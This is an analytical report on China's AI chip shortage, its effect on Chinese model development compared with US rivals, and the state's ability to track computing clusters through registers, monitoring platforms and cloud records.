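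Meituan's case is stronger evidence that Chinese chips can handle large training runs. Meituan is a private company, its model is competitive, and the run was about three times as large as V3's. But it had been preparing since 2023 and had to write much of the software itself. A start-up training on Ascends in 2026 would have an easier time, because Huawei and its partners have published many of their methods, but it would still need specialists it wouldn't need if it used Nvidia chips.

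The public record is also skewed towards successful runs, because companies announce those. The failure of R2 became known only through unnamed sources, and other failed attempts may have stayed private. A successful final run also does not show that the chips are good for research. Before a large run, developers train many smaller models to compare designs, and a new design often needs new kernels. If each kernel takes weeks to write for Ascends and days for Nvidia chips, researchers will test fewer ideas on Ascends.

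A few large organisations that work closely with Huawei can therefore pre-train models on thousands of Ascends, but China's leading model developers don't yet normally choose to. Staff at one Chinese computing centre told 数智前线 they hoped more domestic chips would be able to handle everything from training to inference, but expected this to require strong chip companies and their customers to work together. DeepSeek has started some of that work. On 26 November it published code for the Ascend 950 that reached up to 98.5 per cent of the chip's theoretical maximum in one attention operation, according to Yicai Global. The code is for prefill, so it helps DeepSeek serve models rather than train them.

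## Does the chip shortage slow Chinese AI development?

The shortage probably does slow Chinese AI development, so far by months rather than years, although nobody has measured the effect directly. Tencent's executives blame it for delays, and the founder of MiniMax calls computing power the main limit on his company's latest model. Yet the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. That small gap is weaker evidence against a slowdown than it looks, partly because China's leading models of 2026 probably still rely heavily on Nvidia chips.

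China's supply of computing power is growing despite the shortage. It reached 2,592 exaflops for AI at the end of September, 146 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Chi and Xu. If that figure is for FP16, it equals about 2.6 million H100s. But demand has grown too. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's database. If Chinese developers kept up that pace while national supply grew 2.5-fold a year, each leading training run would need 1.75 times the previous year's share of the country's chips.

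### Final training runs

China as a whole has enough chips for large training runs, but few individual companies do. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 32,500 H100s for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. That is roughly 1.4 per cent of the 2.3 million H100-equivalents in China. The same run would take a start-up with 5,000 H100s 19 months, by which time the model would be out of date.

Chinese companies would find the largest American runs much harder to match. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, the highest figure in its database. A run of that size would need about 305,000 H100s for 90 days, or 13 per cent of China's total AI computing capacity, which is divided among competing companies. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 used about a ninetieth as much computation as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google trained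 the seven models with the highest estimates. However, about half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest, so it could be missing some large Chinese runs.

### Experiments and reinforcement learning

Most ideas for improving a model fail. A company with few chips can test fewer ideas and may misjudge those it does test. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A company with only enough chips for the smaller test might drop an idea that would have cut the computation needed for its main run by three-quarters.

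No Chinese developer has published a count of the experiments it couldn't run. The closest thing to direct evidence comes from Tang Daosheng, who heads Tencent's cloud business. In August 2026 he wrote in an in-house publication that a serious shortage of computing power across the company had slowed both model training and product development, according to 每经网's *腾讯高管回应“腾讯做AI慢了”质疑* (2026). Tang was answering criticism that Tencent had been slow in AI, so the shortage was a convenient explanation. He also said the company had rebuilt its Hunyuan model several times, which must have taken time too. He wrote three months before the new US rule on overseas data centres, so that rule can't be the whole cause of Tencent's shortage.

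The shortage may now matter most for reinforcement learning, in which a model must generate an enormous number of attempts at its tasks. This takes the same kind of computing as answering users. For M4, released in early December, MiniMax spent the equivalent of 20 per cent of pre-training compute on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning and evaluation together take 30 to 40 per cent of the company's research and development compute.

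MiniMax plans to raise the 20 per cent to 50 per cent, and the benefits had not levelled off at M4's scale, according to 有机大橘子's (2026) review, *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧*. If the pre-training run stayed the same size, the total for the two stages would rise by a quarter. A company that expects more training to help but stops anyway is probably short of chips, time or money, and MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, says his company is short of chips.

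### Serving users

Serving users takes chips away from research, but Tencent appears able to use domestic chips for inference, leaving more of its Nvidia chips for training. Its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, told analysts in November that the US rule had no visible effect on the cloud business because it mainly runs inference (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). He said inference now takes a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, agreed that domestic suppliers should be able to cover inference, particularly for the company's smaller and more efficient models.

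Alibaba sounded less comfortable. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, suggested that cloud growth could slow to between 30 and 45 per cent before recovering to at least 50 per cent by 2028. Alibaba's AI and cloud revenue grew 53 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, to 61 billion yuan ($9.1 billion). If both growth figures cover the same business, it would still be growing quickly, but its revenue in the third quarter of 2027 would be 5 to 15 per cent lower than at the current growth rate.

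If developers were badly short of chips for inference, they would probably charge high prices, answer slowly or limit use. Prices show little sign of such a shortage. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same as OpenAI charges for GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). MiniMax's M4 costs less than many smaller Chinese models. 有机大橘子 found M4 slow, with even a web page taking ten minutes or more, but attributes this to the model's very long reasoning.

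Prices are an imperfect guide to the chip shortage. A start-up may sell at a loss to win customers, and a company can ration its service without raising the price. In February 2025 DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments from developers for nearly three weeks because it lacked server capacity. Its lower off-peak prices encourage customers to use chips that might otherwise be idle.

Open weights reduce the load on Chinese data centres, where chips are scarce, because companies abroad can run the models on their own Nvidia chips. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day across its service. However, much of the revenue then goes to the company that hosts the model instead of its developer.

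### Engineers' time

DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Ascends is still the clearest reported case of unfamiliar chips delaying a leading model. MiniMax is a less dramatic example. 凤凰网科技's *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax“重生故事”* (2026) reports that the company rebuilt about 80 per cent of its infrastructure in the year before M4, after its previous model, M3, had disappointed.

It is hard to say how much of that work the shortage caused. MiniMax also abandoned other goals after M3 and moved the whole company to language models, so poor focus may have been part of the problem. Yan argues that extreme efficiency is a precondition for better models as well as a way to save money. Some of the rebuilding would presumably have been worthwhile even if MiniMax had plenty of Nvidia chips.

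Adapting finished models to different AI chips is getting easier. Chi and Xu report that FlagOS, a software system from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, supports 35 AI chips and that developers can adapt a new model to 12 of them within a day. This helps with inference, but a team that invents a new kind of layer still has to make it run fast enough for training.

### What the companies say about delay

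On 18 November, two days after the US announced its new rule, Lau told analysts that Tencent faced limits on both renting computing power and building its own. He said this would inevitably hurt training and might delay the next version of Hunyuan, according to 钛媒体's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026). "It sets everyone back in China," Lau said. He did not say how long the delay might be, and added that Tencent's training was becoming more efficient every year.

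Three days later, the Hunyuan team told users on Reddit that it was investing heavily in reinforcement learning and wanted its next model to be much bigger, as reported in Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models*. A much bigger model would take longer to train even with a steady supply of chips. Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion) on capital investment in the third quarter, more than six times as much as a year earlier. Not all of that went on chips, but the company clearly isn't short of money, and it was expanding rapidly just before the rule came in.

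In September, Alibaba set a target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032, according to China Daily's *Alibaba targets 20 GW of global data-center capacity by 2032* (2026). 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调* reports that two months later Wu said the company might lower the target and reduce its capital spending because of changes in computing policy around the world. The company would invest more in domestic computing power, with the heaviest spending in 2027 and the first half of 2028. 财新网 adds that Alibaba expects most of its new AI computing power to come from its own T-Head chips after 2027.

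A lower target for 2032 is weak evidence about Alibaba's models in 2027. Wu said it was "too early" to know the effect on Qwen. He also said that T-Head's current chips could support training even "ultra-large-scale" models. Alibaba has an interest in making that claim because it plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and no well-documented Qwen training run yet supports the claim.

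Yan was the most direct. At a company event on 6 December, he gave M4 50 out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint in building it, according to Chi and Xu. He also promised a stronger version soon. A low score makes the next version easier to sell, and a shortage makes M4's results look more impressive.

All these executives benefit from blaming chips, because it excuses slow products, lowers investors' expectations and strengthens the argument that US controls do harm. Lau's statement is still fairly credible, because he was giving investors bad news about training while his colleague told them that the cloud business was fine. For MiniMax, the design of M4 is better evidence than Yan's score. The company reworked the model so that it could keep most of its working memory on solid-state drives, which are far slower than HBM. It would have had much less reason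 to do this if HBM had been plentiful.

Maybank's Benjamin Ho told Kok, Yew and Ng (*Jensen Huang is back*, 2026) that the development and release of new models would "slow down significantly" and that the problem would probably get worse in the coming months.

### How far behind Chinese models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most transparent measure of the gap. For each major open-weight model, it measures the time from the day a publicly available closed model first matched the open model's score to the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

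| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and public closed models, 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and public closed models, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, and public closed models, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Mozilla | Chinese open-weight models and leading American ones | 4 months |
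| Epoch AI, October 2026 | open-weight and leading models in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The Mozilla figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and Epoch AI's from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

By Raschka's method, the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, and then it suddenly shrinks. Its growth between November and December therefore doesn't mean that Kimi K3.1 Pro got worse. The gap also depends on the starting date. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 12 days before it released the weights. Counting from then, the gap at launch was only 52 days.

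A single index can also hide weaknesses. The gap Epoch AI finds in cybersecurity is about twice as long as the general gap Raschka finds, which suggests that open-weight models fall further behind on some difficult work than on the average task. Cloutier and colleagues warn against using one set of benchmarks for models of all periods, since every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. A test no longer separates good models once most of them can pass it.

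Rankings also change quickly. In October, Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro a score of 55 on its other measure, the Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5. By early December, 有机大橘子 reported that K3.1 Pro and M4 shared a score of 47, with 11 closed models ahead of them. Raschka notes that the index's tests change between versions, so a new version may explain the lower score and some of the fall in rank. Newer closed models probably also account for some of the fall in rank.

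These gaps are between open and closed models, which isn't the same as the gap between China and the US. Some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, and Raschka's comparison leaves those out. Having plenty of chips also isn't enough to produce a leading model. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and can buy Nvidia chips freely, yet its Ergo model is almost twice as far behind as Moonshot's.

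### Unreleased models

American developers have stronger models than the ones they sell. On 4 December Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published data on three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model was well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Raschka acknowledges that developers may have reached a given score earlier with private models. For example, K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which came out at the start of September. If Anthropic had finished that model two months before releasing it, K3.1 Pro would have been about five months behind on 3 December instead of three. Chinese developers have unreleased models too, so we can't simply add Anthropic's waiting time to the public gap. But a company trying to win customers from the leaders has more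 reason to release quickly than the leaders do.

The unreleased models matter for future progress because their developers can use them in research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the work of improving algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That research also needs chips, so a company with better private models and more chips to run them could pull ahead well before its public products showed it.

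### Efficiency and learning from other models

The chip shortage has pushed Chinese developers towards very efficient designs such as M4. For each token, M4 uses only the blocks of the KV cache most likely to matter, about 0.2 per cent of the data. It also predicts which blocks the next layer will need and fetches them from a solid-state drive while the chip is still working on the current layer, so the slow drive causes no delay.

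MiniMax reports that, compared with the previous version, M4 needs a quarter as much KV cache per token, processes prompts 4.48 times as fast and generates text 8 times as fast. Yan also claimed a 55-fold gain in "overall efficiency" in two months, but that number is hard to compare with the others without a definition.

MiniMax says that M4 on Huawei's 950DT delivers three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300 at 100 tokens per second for each user. The 950DT has half the GB300's memory and 13 per cent of its computing power. This is an impressive result for M4's design, but because it compares two different models, it doesn't show that the 950DT is the better chip. M4 would probably run much faster on a GB300 too. Epoch AI similarly argues that algorithms that need less memory bandwidth would ease constraints for both Huawei and Nvidia. Efficiency therefore lets Chinese developers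 do more with their chips, but it narrows the gap with their rivals only if those rivals don't adopt the same methods or have less need of them.

Developers can also save computing power through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In DeepSeek's own tests in 2025, a model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from a mathematics competition after training on answers from DeepSeek's R1. When it was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead, it solved 47 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission. Distillation is better suited to catching up than to taking the lead, because the stronger model has to exist first. A follower that relied on it could stay a few months behind the leader with far fewer chips.

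### Kaplan's figure

Some surprising evidence against the importance of chips comes from Anthropic. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. If a leading model needs so little compute, a Chinese developer with 30,000 or 40,000 H100s could train one in a few months.

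"Most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic's largest models, such as Fable, could still have used more. OpenAI may also train differently, since the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is more than nine times Kaplan's figure. That estimate could be too high, as McCandlish says outside estimates for Claude have been.

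Even if every Claude model were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the final run would account for only part of the computing power used, because Anthropic first had to run experiments to find the algorithms that made such a small run sufficient. Kaplan still ranks computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His figure suggests that the shortage does little to stop Chinese developers from reusing known training methods. It could still do a lot to stop them from discovering new ones, and the leading American companies don't publish theirs.

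### What a small gap can show

Moonshot most likely trained Kimi K3.1 Pro on Nvidia chips, so the model's position is weak evidence of how well Moonshot would do with only Huawei's Ascend chips. Moonshot may have used Nvidia chips from old stock or in data centres abroad. Headlines that contrast a three-month gap with Huawei's tiny output are comparing the model with chips that probably weren't used to train it.

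A change in chip supply also takes a long time to affect models, because a company has to receive the chips, install them, run experiments, and then pre-train and post-train a model. K3.1 Pro, for example, is a post-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Most of its training therefore happened at least four months before the US restricted overseas rentals. No model released in 2026 can show the effect of that rule.

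A developer can narrow the gap with closed models without training a new base model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind them at release, and post-training alone reduced the lag to 64 days for its successor, K3.1 Pro. Moonshot can repeat this for a while, but each round of reinforcement learning takes chips, and at some point it will need a stronger base model.

Four years of US restrictions have not kept Chinese developers from producing models close to the public frontier, which rules out the strongest claims for chip controls. But the small gap doesn't establish where those developers would be with a free choice of chips. With as many chips as their American rivals, they might have matched those rivals or released open-weight models ahead of them. Tencent's experience in 2026 suggests that at least one large company would have moved faster.

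### What to expect in 2027

Overseas data centres have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences for their large Chinese customers, and many Chinese companies will start 2027 with training runs already under way. If the shortage becomes more serious, its effect should be clearest in models released in the second half of that year. Domestic production is unlikely to make up the loss by then. Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026, after which the company would depend on Chinese-made and smuggled memory.

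A binding shortage would probably produce fewer new base models and more post-trained versions of old ones. MiniMax would struggle to raise reinforcement learning compute to 50 per cent of pre-training compute. Tencent's much bigger Hunyuan would arrive late or be smaller than planned. Alibaba's cloud growth would be closer to 30 per cent than 45, and users would see higher prices, slower answers or tighter limits at busy hours. By Raschka's measure, new Chinese models would be perhaps five or six months behind at release, compared with two or three for the last two Kimi models.

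If the chip shortage doesn't hold them back, Chinese companies should keep releasing new base models two to four months behind closed models, and prices should keep falling. That could happen if the US grants many licences, Beijing lets in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, or efficiency improves fast enough. Only the last of these would be good evidence that chips matter less than most people think.

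A wider gap alone wouldn't prove that chips were responsible, because American developers may have sped up. If Ergo and later American open-weight models fall behind the closed models as fast as the Chinese ones do, the cause probably isn't China's chip supply. A shortage should also hurt Moonshot and MiniMax more than Alibaba, which has its own chip unit, T-Head, so chips would be a less convincing explanation if all three slowed down equally.

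## Can Beijing see and control what runs on domestic chips?

Beijing can find out where China's large AI clusters are, how many chips they hold and, for many rented chips, who the customers are. It has also used public funding and import approvals to influence which chips some data centres install. But its records don't show what a model is for, and most cover Nvidia's chips as well as Huawei's. Domestic chips mainly give the government a better count of new chips and more influence over who gets them.

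Compute governance means using chips and data centres to observe or control AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the usual reasons it could work: large numbers of chips are detectable and easy to count, advanced training needs many of them, and few companies supply them. A government can act when companies make chips, buy them, choose sites for data centres, or run the chips. In China, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, matter at several of these points.

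| Point | Instruments in use | Who holds them | What officials can learn | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | state shareholdings, informal direction | state investment funds, ministries | wafer output, customers | chips already sold |
| Sale | import approval, procurement list, rule for state-funded sites | central regulators | who buys which chips | unofficial imports, chips that firms design for themselves |
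| Siting | land and energy approval, registers, inspections | NDRC, MIIT, local governments | location, size, number of chips | what the chips do |
| Operation | monitoring platforms, registration of AI services | MIIT, local data bureaus, Cyberspace Administration | customers, utilisation, public services | private clusters, a model's purpose |

### Manufacture

State-owned investors, including the national chip fund, hold large stakes in SMIC, and the city government of Hefei helped finance CXMT. Officials therefore don't need a new law to ask how many wafers a factory starts and for which customers. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the government had also begun to intervene in how SMIC divides its output, giving Huawei priority.

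Wafer counts alone give only a rough idea of accelerator output, because Huawei can get about three times as many 950s as 910Cs from one wafer. Officials also need to know how many packages pass the final test. Beijing can ask Huawei for that number, which outside researchers have to estimate.

The state's influence over factories matters more when chip designers have no other manufacturer to turn to. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) describes chip firms strengthening their ties with Chinese suppliers after the US rules of November. A designer that depends entirely on SMIC can't easily ignore officials who influence SMIC's order book. But this influence extends only to future chips, because owning part of a factory doesn't help the government trace chips that have already left it.

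### Sale

The strictest known rule on purchases covers data centres that have received any state funds. In 2025, officials told new projects of this kind to use only domestic AI chips, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove their foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case, according to China Economic Review's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*.

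This rule could affect a lot of computing power. Reuters found that AI data-centre projects had attracted more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021, according to TechInformed. The government did not announce the guidance publicly (eWeek, *China Blocks Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centers*), so it is hard to know how strictly officials enforce it or how many exceptions they make. The 2025 guidance has already forced projects to change their orders, while the $295 billion plan for a national network is still a draft (Constantin, 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*).

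Beijing also learns which companies are getting H200s when it approves imports of the chips. It knows much less about chips that arrive unofficially, which buyers have good reason to keep quiet about. AsiaOne reports that small quantities of H200s have arrived through intermediaries and indirect routes. Sellers on the mainland have also offered servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which US rules restrict, for more than 20 million yuan each.

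A rule on purchases also doesn't cover chips that companies keep for their own use, such as the T-Head chips in Alibaba's data centres and the Ascends in Huawei's cloud. Officials would have to ask the two companies how many they have.

### Data-centre sites

A company would struggle to hide a large training cluster from the Chinese state, though it could hide a few servers. A large cluster needs land from a local government, a connection to an electricity grid run by state-owned companies and, for a large project, an energy review before construction. The government also steers builders towards particular places through "East Data, West Computing", a programme the NDRC launched in 2022 with eight planned national clusters. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (2025) reports that by mid-2024 the state had directly invested over $6.1 billion in these clusters, which had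 attracted more than $28 billion from other sources.

MIIT keeps a national register of computing centres with more than 100 standard racks. In *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025), Shanghai's economy and information commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会) tells operators to enter each such centre individually and defines a standard rack as 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is 250 kilowatts. Huawei's CloudMatrix needs about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so roughly 170 of its 910Cs would reach the threshold. Together they have the peak performance of about 135 H100s, which would take more than two years to repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3.

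The register should therefore include every cluster that could train a leading model. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 probably used between 25,000 and 50,000 Ascend 910Cs, which would draw about 36 to 73 megawatts. Even 36 megawatts is more than 140 times the threshold.

In April 2025 the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration also ran a nationwide census of computing sites that were built, under construction or planned. Shanghai's instructions, *上海市经济和信息化委员会关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025), required companies to report their number of chips and the domestic share. Companies supplied these figures themselves, on stamped paper and a USB stick. The city's economy and informatization commission threatened to hold them accountable for false data, but it would need inspections to find it.

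Energy inspectors already visit some of these sites. 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026) covers computing facilities with at least 800 standard racks, equivalent to 2 megawatts or about 1,400 Huawei 910Cs. The inspectors check whether a site wastes electricity, but they could also count its chips if a ministry told them to.

Electricity use can confirm that a site is busy. But as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, it can't by itself distinguish AI training from weather simulation or financial modelling. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm.

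Local governments have their own reasons to approve data centres. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a nationwide scramble in which towns and counties have won investments from some major cities, amid fears of overbuilding. A county that wants the investment may not look closely for problems. According to Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers*, Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia reportedly offer electricity discounts of up to 50 per cent to large sites with domestic chips. At the electricity price assumed earlier, that would save about $500 a year on each 910C. The discount roughly offsets the cost of the extra electricity that Huawei's chips use, but it is too small to decide which accelerator a company buys.

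### Monitoring and scheduling platforms

Officials already add up the country's AI computing power, which the National Data Administration put at 1.59 million petaflops for the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). In January 2026, MIIT ordered automated monitoring of computing resources to be in place in all 31 mainland provinces and at key computing companies by the end of the year, according to 环球网.

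Xiamen, a port city in south-eastern China, has published unusually detailed instructions for its own platform. *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025) is a technical specification for operators that connect their computing centres to it. They have to send the following data:

- the ID, brand, model and peak performance of every accelerator
- the name, official company code and industry of every customer
- each customer's daily use of domestic and Nvidia computing power
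- 24 hourly readings a day of how busy each customer's accelerators, memory and network are
- the price, dates and intended use of each contract, along with the contract files

The city could learn a lot about a customer's business from this, and could identify a company that suddenly rented several thousand chips and kept them busy day and night. But the specification has no field for a model's name or for whether the customer is training or running it. Operators choose the intended use from 13 categories, such as transport, healthcare, finance and agriculture, and none of them is AI development. Operators also supply each accelerator's ID, so an entry doesn't prove that the chip is there.

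The specification applies to "public" resource pools, so it may not cover Alibaba's or Meituan's internal training clusters. MIIT's order could fill part of that gap because it covers key companies as well as provinces, but the published description concerns computing resources and doesn't mention models. The order's deadline is the end of December 2026, so it is too early to know how complete the national system will be.

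Scheduling would give the government more control than monitoring, because an operator that assigns jobs to chips can also refuse them. MIIT's *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025) aims to connect leading firms' public computing power by 2026 and most of the country's by 2028. 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *关于组织开展国家算力互联互通行业节点建设的通知* (2026) explains that a central node would give each resource a unique identifier, and that trading and scheduling would follow common rules.

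One part of this network is already working. The Guiyang Daily's *织就算力一张网* (2026) describes a centre in Zhengzhou that has tens of thousands of domestic accelerators and handles work from Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. An executive at Sugon, a Chinese server maker, told the newspaper that scheduling had raised utilisation across the network from below 50 per cent to full capacity. Sugon has an interest in the project's success, so the claim may be overstated.

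The wider network is much less unified. In January 2026 the state-run China Academy of Information and Communications Technology wrote in *算力互联网体系架构研究报告* that users still struggle to find, move and make good use of computing power across regions, owners and types of chip. Tencent's Tang Daosheng told the China Securities Journal (2026), in *算力网系统远比想象复杂*, that matching different jobs to suitable computing power is very complex. In the same newspaper Fang Lei, head of the computing provider DataCanvas, argued that users should decide how to divide their work among clouds because they care most about the cost. A company that followed this advice would spread its training records among several operators.

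Joining a platform can also be voluntary. In June 2026, Shanghai invited suppliers to connect to its monitoring and scheduling platform, offering introductions to customers and possible funding, according to *上海市数据局、上海市通信管理局关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026). Under *江西省算力券（数据券）管理办法*, Jiangxi province redeems vouchers for rented computing power through its own platform, so companies that want the subsidy have to use the platform.

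These subsidies are probably too small to attract large developers. *厦门市人民政府办公厅关于加快推进智能算力发展和应用的通知* (2024) limits Xiamen's computing subsidies to 50 million yuan a year citywide, and the subsidies cover at most half of a company's costs. ByteDance's reported order from Cambricon would be worth about 240 times that annual limit. A small company may accept the reporting to get cheaper chips, but ByteDance would do so only under a legal obligation or political pressure.

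### What chipmakers and cloud companies can observe

A chipmaker knows each accelerator's serial number and its first buyer. The driver, the software that lets a computer use the chip, can record faults, temperature and usage. These records stay on the customer's machines unless the customer sends them to the maker. If a customer keeps its training cluster off the public internet, Huawei would learn little from the chips themselves after delivery.

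Huawei probably learns more from the engineers who help customers such as DeepSeek and iFlytek train on its chips. An engineer who fixes a failing run can see its size, its software and often the design of the model. Huawei can also pressure a customer by withholding spare parts or support. That pressure will weaken as customers gain experience and Huawei opens more of CANN's source code.

Cloud companies can observe much more because they run the machines. Their billing and maintenance systems already record which chips a customer rented and for how long, how the chips were networked, and how much power they used. Ansari rates monitoring based on this data as possible today. Researchers have also developed software to recognise AI training from power, network and chip activity, with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model.

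Even with that accuracy, many alarms would be false if training runs are rare. Suppose 100 of 2,000 jobs are training runs, and the software classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It would flag 95 training runs and 95 other jobs, so half its alarms would be false. Checking only very large jobs would remove most of the false alarms, but a developer could still disguise a run or split it among several providers. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested the software against deliberate evasion.

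Cloud records can put a ceiling on the size of a training run. If a customer rents 8,192 of Huawei's 910Cs for 30 days, the most arithmetic they could do is:

8,192 × 0.78 × 10¹⁵ × 2.59 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations

The actual total depends on utilisation. At the 12 to 34 per cent that the Shenzhen group achieved with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same rental would provide 1.9 to 5.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Xiamen's hourly readings wouldn't reveal the actual total, because a chip can be busy all the time while using only a small part of its peak arithmetic performance.

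None of these records shows what a model is for. A run that teaches a model to find software flaws can use the same chips, electricity and network traffic as one that teaches it medicine. A cloud company that hosts the finished model could read users' questions and the answers, but a customer who rents only the chips can encrypt its files. Chinese law obliges network operators to assist police and state security investigations, so officials could demand more than the routine records, but they would first need a reason to suspect that customer.

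### Registering AI services

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, has a more direct way to learn about models. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. Hundreds of services have registered. Regulators can ask where the training data came from, what type of data it is, and how the algorithm works. Chinese companies have had to give the government details of their recommendation algorithms since 2022, according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*.

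These rules apply whatever chips a company uses. They encourage developers to choose secure and trustworthy chips but set no limit on the computing power used in training. They also exempt research and internal use as long as the company doesn't offer the model to the public in China. A developer could therefore finish a very capable model and use it internally before having to register.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told The New York Times that China's rules focus more on controlling information and protecting data than California's AI law does. California requires large developers to plan for a model escaping human control or causing many deaths. The CAC's system is better suited to finding a chatbot that gives forbidden political answers than a dangerous model that has no public users.

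### Rules on frontier risks

China's government nevertheless introduced a safety framework in 2024 that covered the possible loss of human control over AI, and expanded the framework in 2025, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). Officials are now writing more specific rules for AI agents, meant to keep users in control of decisions. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the state has also begun building a benchmark to test models for problems including data leaks and false answers.

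Binding law on AI is still limited. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added an article that commits the state to better AI risk prevention and security supervision but sets no detailed duties for companies, as Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* explains. China has published no official draft of a comprehensive AI law.

The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it in 2025, according to Geopolitechs. In its 2026 plan, the council again promises to speed up comprehensive legislation, with computing power and supply-chain security among the areas to cover, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). In November, officials described planned safety standards for both development and deployment. AiSeek's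 *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of news reports, found no timetable for them.

The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is almost exactly at that level. China could enforce a similar threshold using its register and monitoring platforms, which would help officials identify the few companies with enough chips to cross it. But China has no such rule yet, so no one has a duty to check the model a very large cluster produces, even if officials know about the cluster.

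### Tracking functions in chips

Beijing objects to foreign control over the chips China uses. On 31 July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 and asked for supporting documents. It cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips, and claims that Nvidia already had mature technology to track chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had "backdoors" that would let outsiders access or control them. China had earlier banned products from the American memory maker Micron from critical infrastructure, according to StratNews Global's *China Orders State-Funded Data Centres To Use Domestic AI Chips*.

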